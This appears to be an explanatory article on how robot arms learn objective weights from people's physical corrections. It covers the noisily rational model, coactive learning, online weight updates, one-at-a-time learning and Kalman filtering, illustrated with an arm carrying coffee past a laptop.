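# Learning a robot's objective from physical corrections, and noticing when no candidate objective explains them

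## A robot with a designed objective and a person who corrects it

Learning from physical corrections is a branch of robotics in which a robot revises its objective when a person pushes, pulls or guides it during a task. The objective is a formula, usually written by an engineer, that scores every way of doing the task, and the robot carries out the movement with the best score. A correction is a sign that the formula is wrong or leaves something out. Researchers study how the robot should revise the formula, preferably before the task is over, and what it should do when no revision available to it would explain the correction.

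Much of the work uses one household scene. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot arm that moves a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. The arm carries the mug so high that the mug would break if it slipped, and the person pushes the arm down. In another task in the paper, the arm has to keep clear of a laptop. The example used from here on combines these tasks. A robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a table, past a laptop and a seated person.

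### From a movement to a cost

At any moment the arm is in some state, which consists of the positions and velocities of its joints. A trajectory is the sequence of states from the start of the task to the end. To compare trajectories the robot needs numbers, and it gets them from features, each of which measures one aspect of a movement. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give their arm three:

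- efficiency, the sum of squared velocities, which is low for smooth and unhurried movements;
- distance from the table, summed over every moment of the trajectory;
- closeness to the laptop, which is zero outside a sphere around the laptop and grows as the cup moves further into it.

The symbol Φ stands for the list of feature totals along a trajectory, and θ for the list of weights, one per feature, that fix how much each total counts. The cost of a trajectory ξ is the weighted sum

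C(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ).

Many papers use a reward instead, which is the cost with the sign reversed. Planning means finding the trajectory with the lowest cost. A real arm's planner uses an optimisation program to search a continuous range of trajectories. This example uses just two paths and invented numbers to show how the weights affect which path is chosen. Efficiency and the laptop both have weight 1, and only the weight on height changes.

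| Path | Efficiency | Height | Laptop | Cost if height weighs 0.2 | Cost if height weighs 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 8 | 1 | 6.6 | 9.8 |
| Low | 6 | 3 | 1 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The arm takes the high path with the smaller weight and the low path with the larger one, switching at a weight of 0.4. The person sees the cup travelling too high but never sees these numbers.

The hypothesis space is the set of all cost functions the robot can represent, which here means every weighting of the three features. One of these cost functions ignores the table, and another keeps the cup almost touching it. None depends on anything besides speed, the table and the laptop.

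### The designer's weights as a starting belief

The arm arrives with weights that its designer chose, but there are good reasons not to treat them as final. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, to write a reward function for a small grid world. The agent has to drink before it can eat, and its goal is to avoid hunger. Of the experts, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy departed significantly from what they intended. They tended to judge how good each situation was on its own, whereas the algorithm adds up reward over time. For instance, if being hungry but not thirsty earns too much, the best plan is to stay at the water and drink. Results from a grid world may not carry over to a kitchen, but the designer of a household arm has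 a harder job because they have never met the person who will sit at the table.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the settings the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer expects her robot to cross grass and dirt on its way to a target. She never thinks of lava, so she sets no penalty for it. Her training maps contain no lava either, so a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour on them, and her choice doesn't show whether she wants the robot to avoid it. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward the better the behaviour it produces in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. From that assumption it infers a probability distribution over true rewards, which stays wide for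 any weight the training maps did not test. The simulated robot then planned for the worst case among samples from this distribution and avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward literally could drive into it. The same caution would also keep the robot away from an unforeseen pot of gold. A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines them as separate observations of the true reward. If the coffee arm's designer tuned it on an empty table, its laptop weight is about as weak a guide to what the designer wants as the engineer's weight on lava.

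Research on corrections usually handles the designer's weights more simply. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, start from a prior, a probability distribution that describes the robot's belief before anyone touches it. Theirs is a bell curve around the designer's weights θ₀:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α).

Weightings close to the designer's are the most probable, and a larger α lets the robot move away from them more easily. This is cruder than inverse reward design because the curve is equally wide in every direction, so a weight that the designer tested for weeks is initially as easy to change as one the designer never thought about.

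### Learning from what a person chooses

Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new belief once a correction arrives. For each weighting, the robot multiplies its old probability by the probability that a person with those preferences would have made this correction, and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

P(θ | correction) = P(correction | θ) × P(θ) / P(correction).

The rule needs a model of how people behave. If people corrected robots perfectly, one push would rule out every weighting under which a different push would have been better. Real pushes are clumsy, so researchers use the noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, in which a person usually picks a good option and sometimes a worse one:

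P(option | θ) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the option under θ).

The number β sets how closely the person's choices follow costs. At β = 0, the person picks among all options with equal probability. As β grows, the person becomes more likely to choose the lowest-cost option, and at very large β almost never errs.

In the two-path example, suppose the robot considers only two weights for height, giving 80% probability to the designer's 0.2 and 20% to 0.6. The person pushes the cup from the high path to the low one. With β = 1, a person who gives height a weight of 0.2 would choose the low path about 27% of the time, and one who gives it 0.6 would do so about 73% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the push raises the probability of the larger weight from 20% to about 40%. With β = 5 the same push raises it to 97%, and with β = 0 it stays at 20%, because a random push carries no information. How much the robot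 learns from a correction therefore depends heavily on β, which most methods fix in advance.

The example leaves out how a brief push at one point becomes a preference between whole trajectories, which later methods had to work out. It also assumes that the person had only two options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) makes such assumptions explicit. In its account, a robot can interpret many kinds of human behaviour with one formula, provided someone specifies which options the person was choosing among and which trajectory each option leads to. For a correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and for a designed objective, they are all the objectives the designer could have written, so inverse reward design is a case of the same model. Assuming the wrong set of options distorts the inference. *Learning from Human Corrections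 through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), which uses 876 corrections from 120 people, makes the weaker assumption that a corrected movement is better than the one it replaced. The corrected movement is not necessarily what the person would like best, since it may only be an acceptable recovery from a bad position.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential by assuming that a person's choices are, on average, within some margin of the best available, and then taking the distribution that assumes as little as possible beyond that. A wider margin gives a lower β. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives the exponential from the requirement that the ratio of two options' probabilities depend only on the gap between their values, whatever other options are available. With three options, the ratio of the first to the second times the ratio of the second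 to the third must equal the ratio of the first to the third. The gaps add while the ratios multiply, and the exponential is the only increasing function that turns sums into products.

Pitis means this as a rule for how an artificial agent ought to choose, so it is not evidence that people choose this way. The requirement also fails when some options are near-copies of one another. If ten of eleven equally good replies are paraphrases of a single reply, the formula gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. The same problem arises with pushes on a robot arm, because many slightly different pushes lower the cup and the probabilities depend on how finely the robot divides them up. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) study language models trained on human comparisons. They object to the fixed β because it treats mistakes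 as uniform noise, when people's misjudgements are systematic and vary with the situation. For example, someone reaching up from a low chair may push the cup sideways every time they mean to push it down, and no value of β describes a consistent error in one direction.

The value of β is also meaningful only once the scale of the weights is fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict θ to vectors of length one. The invented weights above are not scaled this way, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

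### Not knowing the weight, and not having the feature

When the person pushes the cup down, the robot may be uncertain how much height above the table matters to them. Bayes' rule can handle this ordinary uncertainty because the robot has a feature for height, and some of its weightings make the low path best. Further pushes shift probability towards those weightings.

Suppose instead that the person pushes the robot's arm away from their body because they do not want hot coffee passing close to their chest. None of the three features measures distance from the body, so no weighting of them can represent what the person wants. Bobu and colleagues use this missing feature as an example of misspecification, where the person's objective lies outside the hypothesis space.

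The robot still updates its belief. If the push leaves all three features unchanged, it is equally probable under every weighting, so the belief stays the same and the arm plans the same path past the person's chest. The outcome is worse if the push happens to bring the cup nearer the laptop. Such a push is more probable under weightings that give little importance to the laptop, so those weightings gain probability. The robot then becomes more willing to carry coffee over a laptop, although the person was trying to move the cup away from their chest.

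The fault is that Bayes' rule only compares the robot's candidate weightings with each other. A push takes effort, and a person whose preferences matched one of the weightings would be unlikely to make a push that improved nothing on the robot's list, so the push is improbable under all of them. But if one weighting gives the push a probability of 0.001 and another 0.002, the robot's belief shifts toward the second exactly as much as if the figures had been 0.3 and 0.6. The overall probability of the correction, P(correction), differs between the two cases, but the rule divides by it, which removes the difference from the new belief. Keeping a full distribution over weights instead of a single best guess does not help. As Bobu and colleagues point out, methods that do so still infer which hypothesis is correct without testing whether any of them is.

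The early work set this problem aside, and Bajcsy and colleagues state that they take the relevant features as given. One remedy is to give the robot far more features than it is likely to need. Some support for this comes from *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), which analyzes when a robot should follow a person's orders and when it should act on its own estimate of what the person wants. It found that extra features do much less damage than missing ones. A robot with extra features still eventually gained the greatest possible advantage over plain obedience, whereas one with missing features would sometimes have done better to obey.

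A longer list of features still has gaps, however, and makes each correction harder to interpret. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, describe a person dragging a robot arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these effects could be the reason for the correction. They also simulated a preference that the arm should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. A learner with no input for whether the cup was open, which few designers would have thought to include, learned the same penalty for open and closed cups.

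A large hypothesis space can also hide the fact that none of the candidate objectives is right. With enough features, some weighting will explain almost any single push tolerably well, and the robot can attribute the remaining mismatch to the person's imprecision. Bobu and colleagues consider this a basic limit of their approach, and expect that the robot would need much more input from the person to reveal the error. Before it changes any weight, the robot therefore has to decide whether the correction is evidence about which weighting is right or evidence that none of them is.

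## How a push came to count as evidence about the objective (up to 2017)

For decades, a person who pushed a robot arm mid-task could move the arm but could not change its objective. Engineers built arms that gave way safely and then went back to their plan. Separately, machine learning researchers developed ways for a robot to revise its objective from a person's corrections, but the revision took effect only at the next attempt. In 2017, Bajcsy and colleagues combined these two lines of work in an arm that changed the weights in its objective while the person was still pushing and used the new weights for the rest of the movement.

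### An arm that gives way like a spring

The usual way for a robot to respond to contact goes back to Hogan's 1985 paper *Impedance Control*, which is about robots that do work on the things they touch. A robot that sprays paint exerts almost no force on its surroundings, so its controller only has to manage position. In drilling or grinding, the arm and the workpiece push on each other and exchange energy, and Hogan argued that controlling position alone or force alone is then inadequate. His controller follows a planned motion and also sets the arm's impedance, which is the relation between any deviation from that motion and the force with which the arm responds.

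For an arm working near people, engineers usually choose the behaviour of a damped spring:

M(q̈ − q̈_R) + B(q̇ − q̇_R) + K(q − q_R) = u.

Here q is the position of the joints, q_R is their planned position, the dots mark velocity and acceleration, and u is the torque from the person's push. The engineer picks the inertia M, the damping B and the stiffness K. Under a steady push, the arm settles where K(q − q_R) equals u. If the vertical stiffness is 200 newtons per metre, a downward push of 20 newtons holds the cup 10 centimetres below its planned path. When the person lets go, u drops to zero and the cup rises again.

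Hogan regarded the environment as a source of "disturbances" and assumed a controller with two levels. The upper level plans the movement and does not use sensor readings to change its commands during the movement. This suits drilling, where the hole should stay in the planned place even if the metal resists, but it works poorly for the coffee arm, because a person who wants the cup lower has to keep pressing all the way across the table. Losey and colleagues list other common reactions to contact, such as stopping or going limp so that the person can steer. These keep the person safe but do not change the objective the designer wrote.

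### Learning from corrections between runs

In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) wanted outdoor vehicles to learn which terrain to cross. The planner needs a cost for every cell of a map. Engineers set these costs by hand and adjusted them until the vehicle behaved, but they found it much easier to recognise a good route than to write costs that produce one. Ratliff and colleagues therefore took example routes from an expert and searched for weights that give those routes the lowest total cost.

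That condition is too weak by itself, since setting every weight to zero makes all routes equally cheap. They required the expert's route ξ_E to win by a margin:

C(ξ_E) ≤ C(ξ) − L(ξ) for every other route ξ.

The loss L(ξ) measures how far a route departs from the expert's, for instance by counting the places it visits that the expert did not. A slightly different route may score almost as well as the expert's, but a very different one must score much worse. The method picks the smallest weights that meet these conditions, with a penalty for any violation. To find them, the program plans the best route under its current weights, compares that route's feature totals with the expert's, and changes the weights to favour the expert's totals. In one test, after training on example routes that kept to the road, the program planned routes that followed roads on a part of the map it had not trained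 on. When the examples were stealthier, so were the routes it planned there.

In the method's online version, the robot plans a route on a new map, sees the right route or a correction to its own, and updates its weights before the next map. Ratliff and colleagues proved that if some weighting meets all the margins, the total loss over n maps grows only slightly faster than √n, so the average loss per map shrinks towards zero. They also mentioned that the weights could be drawn towards a prior belief instead of towards zero, which is how the designer's weights enter the later work on pushes.

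Maximum margin planning treats the route it receives as the right one. An expert can draw a good route on a map, but showing a seven-joint arm the best way to carry a cup means choosing the position of every joint at every moment. Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, asked for much less. Their robot, a two-armed machine called Baxter, moved groceries through a checkout. It proposed a path, and the user either picked a better one from a ranked list or took hold of the arm and moved a single waypoint, one of the positions that make up the path. The corrected path only had to improve on the proposal. This is coactive learning, and its update, in cost form, is

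θ_new = θ_old − [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(proposed path)].

A feature's weight goes down if the corrected path has more of that feature than the proposed path, and up if it has less. A lower weight means a smaller penalty for the feature.

Coactive learning comes with a guarantee about regret, which is how much worse the robot's path is than the best one, judged by the user's true objective. On average, a correction must remove at least some fixed fraction κ of the regret. If the proposed path truly costs 10 and the best path costs 4, then with κ = 0.5 the corrected path may cost at most 7 on average. A slack term ξ̄ records the average amount by which the corrections fall short of this condition. After T corrections,

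average regret ≤ 2R‖θ*‖ / (κ√T) + ξ̄ / κ,

where θ* is the user's true weighting and R is an upper limit on the length of the feature vector Φ. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, give the proof, which is short. Suppose the weights start at zero. Each update adds the difference between the proposed and corrected features, so the dot product of θ* with the learned weights equals the total true improvement from all the corrections. The learned weights also grow slowly. The robot proposed each path because it was the cheapest under the weights of the moment, so an update never points in the direction of the existing weights, and after T corrections their length is at most 2R√T. A dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, which limits the total improvement to 2R√T‖θ*‖. Each correction removes at least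 the fraction κ of the regret, so the total regret is at most 1/κ times that limit, plus the slack. Dividing by T gives the bound.

Under this bound, if users remove only half as large a fraction of the regret with each correction, the robot needs four times as many corrections for the same guarantee. Random errors do little harm, because the condition only has to hold on average. A consistent bias is more serious, because the slack term does not shrink as corrections accumulate. The proof also assumes that the user's true objective lies in the robot's hypothesis space, so the guarantee does not apply when the robot lacks a feature that the user cares about.

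Jain and colleagues reduced this risk by writing many features. They labelled objects with properties such as fragile, sharp, hot, liquid and electronic. They gave each pair of properties its own weights, so the robot could learn to keep any liquid away from any electronic object. Another 75 features described the arm's posture, the object's motion and its distance from nearby surfaces.

In the 2013 experiments, an expert rated 1,300 checkout paths from 1 to 5. Over 20 rounds of feedback, the path that coactive learning ranked first received an average of 89% of the best rating available. A version of maximum margin planning that treated every correction as an ideal path received 45%, because it accumulated contradictory examples. Jain and colleagues had to adapt this older method to a setting it was not meant for, but they also tuned one of its parameters in hindsight to its advantage. Five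 people who had not worked on the project then trained the robot on ten tasks each. They needed about five corrections and five and a half minutes per task, and they moved the arm by hand more often on hard tasks.

In coactive learning, the robot learned only between proposed paths. In the 2016 paper, users first watched these paths in a simulator, because an untrained robot's path could be far from what they wanted. A person who sees the cup travelling too high over the table wants the arm to lower it now, but coactive learning could not turn the force of a push into a corrected path during the movement.

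### Reshaping the path ahead

In *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Losey and O'Malley (2017) pointed out that impedance control lets a person change where the arm is but not where it is heading. In their method, a force applied at one moment also bends the planned path for a fixed time ahead, after which the path rejoins the original. They used constrained optimisation to find a smooth shape for the bend, and required the motor's force to stay continuous at both ends so that the person would feel no jolt. People who tried the method on a haptic device, which a user moves by hand and which pushes back, exerted less force and moved better than with impedance control alone.

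With this method, if the person presses the coffee cup down once and lets go, it stays low for a while and then climbs back to its old height. This happens because the arm has changed its path but not its objective, which still favors the high path. The person has to push again for the next stretch of table.

### From a push to a new set of weights

Bajcsy and colleagues started from the idea that people usually push a robot on purpose, because it is doing the task wrongly. They formalized this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model of acting over time when part of the situation is hidden. The robot can measure its own state, but the true weights, θ, are hidden from it and known only to the person. The person's pushes are the observations from which the robot can infer θ.

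At each moment the cost is

θ · φ(x) + λ‖u‖²,

where φ(x) lists the features of the current state x, u is the person's torque, and λ sets the price of the person's effort. Without the second term, a robot could score well by letting the person do the work. The pushes follow the noisily rational model with β fixed at 1:

P(u | x, u_R, θ) ∝ exp(−Q(x, u_R + u; θ)).

Here u_R is the robot's own torque, and Q is the total cost from this moment on if the two torques act together now and the robot behaves optimally afterwards. The more a push lowers that cost, the more probable it is under θ.

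Solving the POMDP would give the best possible response to every push. The solution would account for what the robot might learn from later pushes, and could include movements made partly to find out what the person wants. But it takes too long to compute for an arm that has to react within milliseconds or seconds. Losey and colleagues mention a toy problem with a four-dimensional state that recent solvers could not solve exactly within a second. The state for a seven-joint arm has fourteen dimensions for positions and velocities, plus the unknown weights. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore simplified the problem in several steps.

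The first step was to separate acting from estimating, using an approximation known as QMDP. The robot plans as though it will know the objective's true weights at the next moment, so it has no reason to experiment and uses each push only to update its belief about them. It also plans without counting on the person to move the arm.

The method then replaces the belief over all possible weights with the single most probable weighting, θ̂. The robot plans the trajectory ξ_R that has the lowest cost under θ̂ and follows it with impedance control. The controller still pulls the robot toward ξ_R like a spring, but ξ_R can now change when θ̂ does.

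The robot also needs to know how probable a push is under each weighting, and computing Q for every candidate θ is too slow. Bajcsy and colleagues avoided this by turning the push into a trajectory. They assumed that the person wants the deformed trajectory

ξ_D = ξ_R + μA⁻¹u,

where u now stands for a list with the person's torque at the current moment and zeros at all others. The number μ sets the size of the deformation, and the matrix A sets its shape. If A were the identity matrix, only the waypoint under the person's hand would move, which would leave a spike in the path. Bajcsy and colleagues used a matrix that ties each waypoint to its neighbours. Take a path with fixed ends and five waypoints between them, and let A penalise changes in the spacing of neighbouring waypoints. A push that lowers the middle waypoint by 3 centimetres then lowers the two beside it by 2 and the outer two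 by 1.

The noisily rational model can now compare whole trajectories:

P(ξ_D | ξ_R, θ) = exp(−θ · Φ(ξ_D) − λ‖ξ_D − ξ_R‖²) / ∫ exp(−θ · Φ(ξ) − λ‖ξ − ξ_R‖²) dξ.

The distance between the two trajectories stands in for the person's effort. The difficulty is the integral, which runs over every trajectory the person could have wanted and has a different value for each θ. Laplace's method approximates such an integral by fitting a bell curve to the function inside it, because the area under a bell curve has a simple formula. Bajcsy and colleagues centred the curve on ξ_R, the best trajectory under the current estimate, and kept only its height there:

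P(ξ_D | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(−θ · [Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_D − ξ_R‖²).

Strictly, the area also depends on θ through the slope and curvature of the cost around ξ_R. These effects are small when λ is large, that is, when people ask only for trajectories close to the planned one.

The designed objective enters as the prior, the bell curve of variance α around the designer's weights θ₀. The most probable weighting after several corrections is the one that minimises

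Σ θ · [Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ_R)] + ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α,

where the sum runs over the corrections so far. The effort term has dropped out because it does not contain θ. Setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

θ̂ = θ₀ − α Σ [Φ(ξ_D) − Φ(ξ_R)].

The estimate is the designer's weights minus α times the summed feature changes. The robot doesn't need to store past corrections, because it can apply the same rule one step at a time, with Φ_D and Φ_R as shorthand for the two feature totals:

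θ' = θ − α(Φ_D − Φ_R).

The size of the learning step, α, is the variance of the prior, so when α is small the person has to push harder or longer to change the weights.

This is the coactive learning update again, apart from the factor α. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge the match. They also note that the rule would become coactive learning if the person had moved a single waypoint, and an online form of maximum margin planning if the person had demonstrated a whole new path. Their contribution was to derive the rule from a model of pushing and to apply it during the task. The derivation also shows how the older responses to contact relate to this one. An arm that never updates θ̂ uses plain impedance control, and one that adopts ξ_D as its new plan without updating θ̂ deforms its path as Losey and O'Malley proposed.

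The approximations also discard information. The size of the step depends only on the difference in features, so it is the same whether the old weights already favoured the deformed trajectory or rated it very poorly. Keeping the full belief would not help at this stage, because multiplying the bell curve of the prior by the approximate probabilities moves its centre but leaves its variance at α. The robot would be as uncertain about the weights after a hundred contradictory corrections as after a hundred consistent ones.

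While the person pushes, the robot deforms the current trajectory, updates the weights, plans again and follows the new plan at every time step. A long push therefore counts as many corrections, which the derivation treats as independent even though they come from a single intention. Losey and colleagues explain that they always plan the new trajectory from the start of the task, even though the arm is already partway through, because if each new plan began at the arm's current position, the spring would never stretch and the person would feel no resistance. Through that resistance, the person can feel where the arm is now heading and judge whether it needs another push.

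### One push on the coffee arm

Suppose the arm has a weight of 0.2 for height above the table and 0.5 for nearness to the laptop. A third feature, efficiency, keeps a fixed weight, as it does in the simulations by Losey and colleagues. The person pushes the cup down, and because of the angle of the push it also drifts a little towards the laptop. With α = 1, the update gives these results:

| Feature | Planned total (Φ_R) | Deformed total (Φ_D) | Change | Old weight | New weight |
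|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above table | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Nearness to laptop | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Under the old weights, these two features add 0.26 to the cost of the planned path and 0.25 to that of the deformed one. The deformed path's advantage of 0.01 was too small to outweigh the planned path's greater efficiency. Under the new weights the features add 0.48 and 0.37, so the advantage grows to 0.11. The update always increases it by α times the squared length of the feature change, here 0.09 + 0.01. With this larger advantage, the arm will carry the cup low over the rest of the table without another push. With α = 0.1, the same push would have moved the weights only to 0.23 and 0.49.

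The weight on the laptop has also fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, although the person didn't want to change it. Suppose that later in the task, a detour would reduce nearness to the laptop by 0.2 but lose 0.09 in efficiency. At the old weight, the reduction in nearness is worth 0.10, which is more than the loss, so the arm would take the detour. At the new weight it is worth only 0.08, so the arm takes the direct route, carrying the coffee closer to the laptop, and the person has to correct it again.

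Longer pushes can make this worse. If the cup kept drifting towards the laptop in the same way for six time steps with α = 1, the laptop weight would drop to −0.1 and the arm would start to steer towards the laptop. The update rule doesn't prevent this. Engineers can choose a smaller α or forbid negative weights, as maximum margin planning allows, but the weight would still move in the wrong direction. Bajcsy and colleagues later responded with a rule that updates one feature at a time.

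### Tests in simulation

Losey and colleagues tested the approximations in simulation in their longer 2021 account of the method. The simulated robot, a point moving in a plane, carried a cup towards a table, and the simulated person wanted the cup lower. They compared the fast approximation with a QMDP solution that kept a full belief over the weights, which was feasible because the unknown weight could only be 0 or 1. The robot initially gave the correct value a probability of 0.1. When the simulated person behaved as the noisily rational model assumes, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the full solution and 0.62 for the fast approximation. The full solution also did better when the person instead guided the cup back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far, and impedance control did much worse than both.

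Using a single estimate and approximate probabilities therefore makes the fast method only a little worse, at least in a problem this small. The comparison doesn't measure how much the QMDP step hurts performance, since both methods use it and neither acts to gain information. One of the two candidate weights was also exactly right, so the simulation didn't test what happens when the person wants something the robot cannot represent.

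Another simulation compared learning from a push with only deforming the path. The arm was about to carry coffee over a laptop, and the simulated person kept guiding it around. Both robots computed the same deformed trajectory from each push. The deforming robot adopted it as the new plan, while the learning robot used it to update the weights and then planned again. The learning robot avoided the laptop by itself after four corrections. The deforming robot's path accumulated local bends, and the person had to make more corrections and exert more effort. Learning the weights also lets one correction apply elsewhere in the same task. If the person pushes the cup closer to one table, the arm will also carry it lower over a second table it has not yet reached.

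### Ten people and a seven-joint arm

Bajcsy and colleagues then compared learning with impedance control on a real seven-joint arm. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, used both versions. After a practice task, in which the arm passed too close to the participant's body, they did three tasks. In one the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high above the table, and in the third it moved the cup over a laptop. Each movement lasted 15 seconds, and participants attempted each task twice with each version. The researchers asked them to get the arm to move as desired with as little intervention as possible.

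When the arm learned, participants used less force (F(1,116) = 86.29) and spent less time pushing (F(1,116) = 75.52), and the movements had lower task cost (F(1,116) = 21.85). An F value compares the variation between the two versions with the remaining variation, and differences this large would be very unlikely if the versions worked equally well (p < 0.0001 for each). The 116 suggests that the analysis counted all 120 attempts as separate observations. Attempts by the same person tend to be similar, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker than these values imply.

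The survey analysis counted people instead, and it also found large differences. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the learning arm's understanding of the task at 5.10, against 1.70 for impedance control. The ratings were 5.10 and 1.25 for how little correction the arm needed, and 4.80 and 1.80 for collaboration. The low scores for impedance control are unsurprising, since some questions asked whether the robot had learned from corrections, and an arm under impedance control could not learn. No participants used an arm that only deformed its path, so the study doesn't establish how much of the benefit came from learning the weights.

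Participants did not find the arm more predictable when it learned. They rated how easily they could anticipate its response at 4.70 with learning and 4.90 without, a difference that was not significant. One said that after a hard enough push the arm would sometimes "seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. A person can feel the spring of an impedance controller directly but has to guess the weights from the movements that follow.

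The experimenters could not know each participant's own preferences, so they chose the correct objective themselves and showed participants the original and desired movements beforehand. The study therefore tested whether people could push an arm towards a movement they had just seen. But a person at home may have only a rough idea of what they want until the arm does something they dislike. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, although none had used this arm before.

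The tasks were also too simple to produce the unintended change in the laptop example. Each had one feature for speed and one for the thing that was wrong, and a single adjustable weight was enough to describe the person's objective, so a clumsy push could not change a second weight by mistake. The measure of task cost covered only the feature that needed correcting, so it would not have registered harm to anything else. Bajcsy and colleagues expected real tasks to involve more features, and wrote that the robot would then have to work out which of them the person was trying to correct.

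## Which part of a correction was meant (from 2018)

A person who pushes the coffee cup down may also tilt it, move it towards the laptop or pull it closer to their body. An arm with seven joints can move in many ways at once, and few people can push it so that only one feature changes. The 2017 update rule also learns from these accidental changes. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning.

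From 2018, researchers looked for ways to separate the intended part of a correction from the unintended part. They used the size of each feature change, the pushes before and after the correction, the person's words, and when the person intervened. These methods all assume that the right objective is already in the robot's hypothesis space, so they can help a robot decide which of its features a push concerned, but not whether it concerned any of them.

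### Changing one weight at a time

In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed one-at-a-time learning, which assumes that the person is trying to correct a single feature at any moment. That feature may change from one moment to the next, so the robot can still learn about several features from one long push. At each time step, the robot has to guess which feature the person is trying to correct.

The guess starts from the robot's own plan. If the robot changed one weight slightly and planned again, the feature totals of its best path would shift in some direction. For feature i, that direction is

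J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_R) / ∂θ_i.

A person who wanted only that weight changed, and who pushed perfectly, would change the features in exactly this direction. Real pushes miss it, so the method makes an observed feature change ΔΦ = Φ_D − Φ_R more probable the better it lines up with J_i:

P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|).

The robot then picks the feature that makes the observed change most probable. Computing J_i during a push is difficult, so Bajcsy and colleagues assumed that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. Under that assumption, the most probable feature is simply the one that changed most. The robot applies the usual update to that feature's weight,

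θ'_i = θ_i − α ΔΦ_i,

and leaves all the others alone. The comparison makes sense only if the features share a scale, so the method normalises them to be equally sensitive.

In the earlier example with α = 1, a push changed height by −0.3 and nearness to the laptop by +0.1, which moved the coffee arm's weights from (0.2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.4). Height changed most, so one-at-a-time learning updates only the height weight and gives (0.5, 0.5). The arm still lowers the cup, but it keeps the detour around the laptop that it would have dropped with a laptop weight of 0.4.

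The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had changed height by −0.1 and nearness by +0.3, one-at-a-time learning would have cut the laptop weight to 0.2 and learned nothing about height. Updating every weight would also have cut the laptop weight to 0.2, but it would at least have raised the height weight to 0.3.

Losey and colleagues tested the rule in simulation with a person who wanted the cup nearer the table and did not care how close it came to their body. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the arm behaved the same whether it updated one weight at a time or all of them. The researchers then made the pushes noisy and biased, so that the person tended to pull the cup towards themselves while lowering it. With these pushes, the person had to correct the arm during 5.24 time steps on average when it updated every weight, and 3.56 when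 it updated one at a time. When the arm updated every weight, it first learned that closeness to the body mattered, and the person had to undo this later in the task.

Twelve people then tried both rules on a real arm that carried a cup to a table. In one task, the arm's only fault was that it carried the cup too high. In the other, it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The experimenters told participants which rule the arm was using and how it worked, but not how to push.

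When both weights were wrong, one-at-a-time learning ended with more accurate weights and a better plan. When only the height weight was wrong, it kept the cup's angle closer to the ideal than the older rule did, but the cup's height was further from the ideal (p < 0.001). This may be because some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, in which case one-at-a-time learning would have updated only the angle weight.

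In both tasks, one-at-a-time learning moved the weights in the wrong direction less often, and participants reported less need to undo what the arm had learned. But they did not push with less force or for less time, and they did not rate their teaching as more successful. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as tasks grow more complex, but the evidence for this is weak because it comes from only two tasks, one with one wrong weight and the other with two.

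### Keeping track of uncertainty

One-at-a-time learning commits to a choice without recording how uncertain it was. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop near a table. The robot learns to avoid both, although the person may not mind it crossing the table. A robot that tracked its uncertainty could be confident that it should avoid the laptop but still unsure about the table.

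They obtained this uncertainty with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. Here the weights are the hidden quantity, and the feature totals of each corrected path are the measurements. For a single weight, let p be the variance of the robot's estimate, n the variance of the noise in people's corrections, and h the amount by which the feature total of the best path falls when the weight rises by one. The update is

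θ' = θ − K(Φ_D − Φ_R), where K = ph / (h²p + n),

and the new variance is

p' = pn / (h²p + n).

The gain K replaces the fixed step size α. The full method uses matrices, so a correction to one feature can also change the weights of other features. It also adds a little variance before each correction, because people may not be sure what they want.

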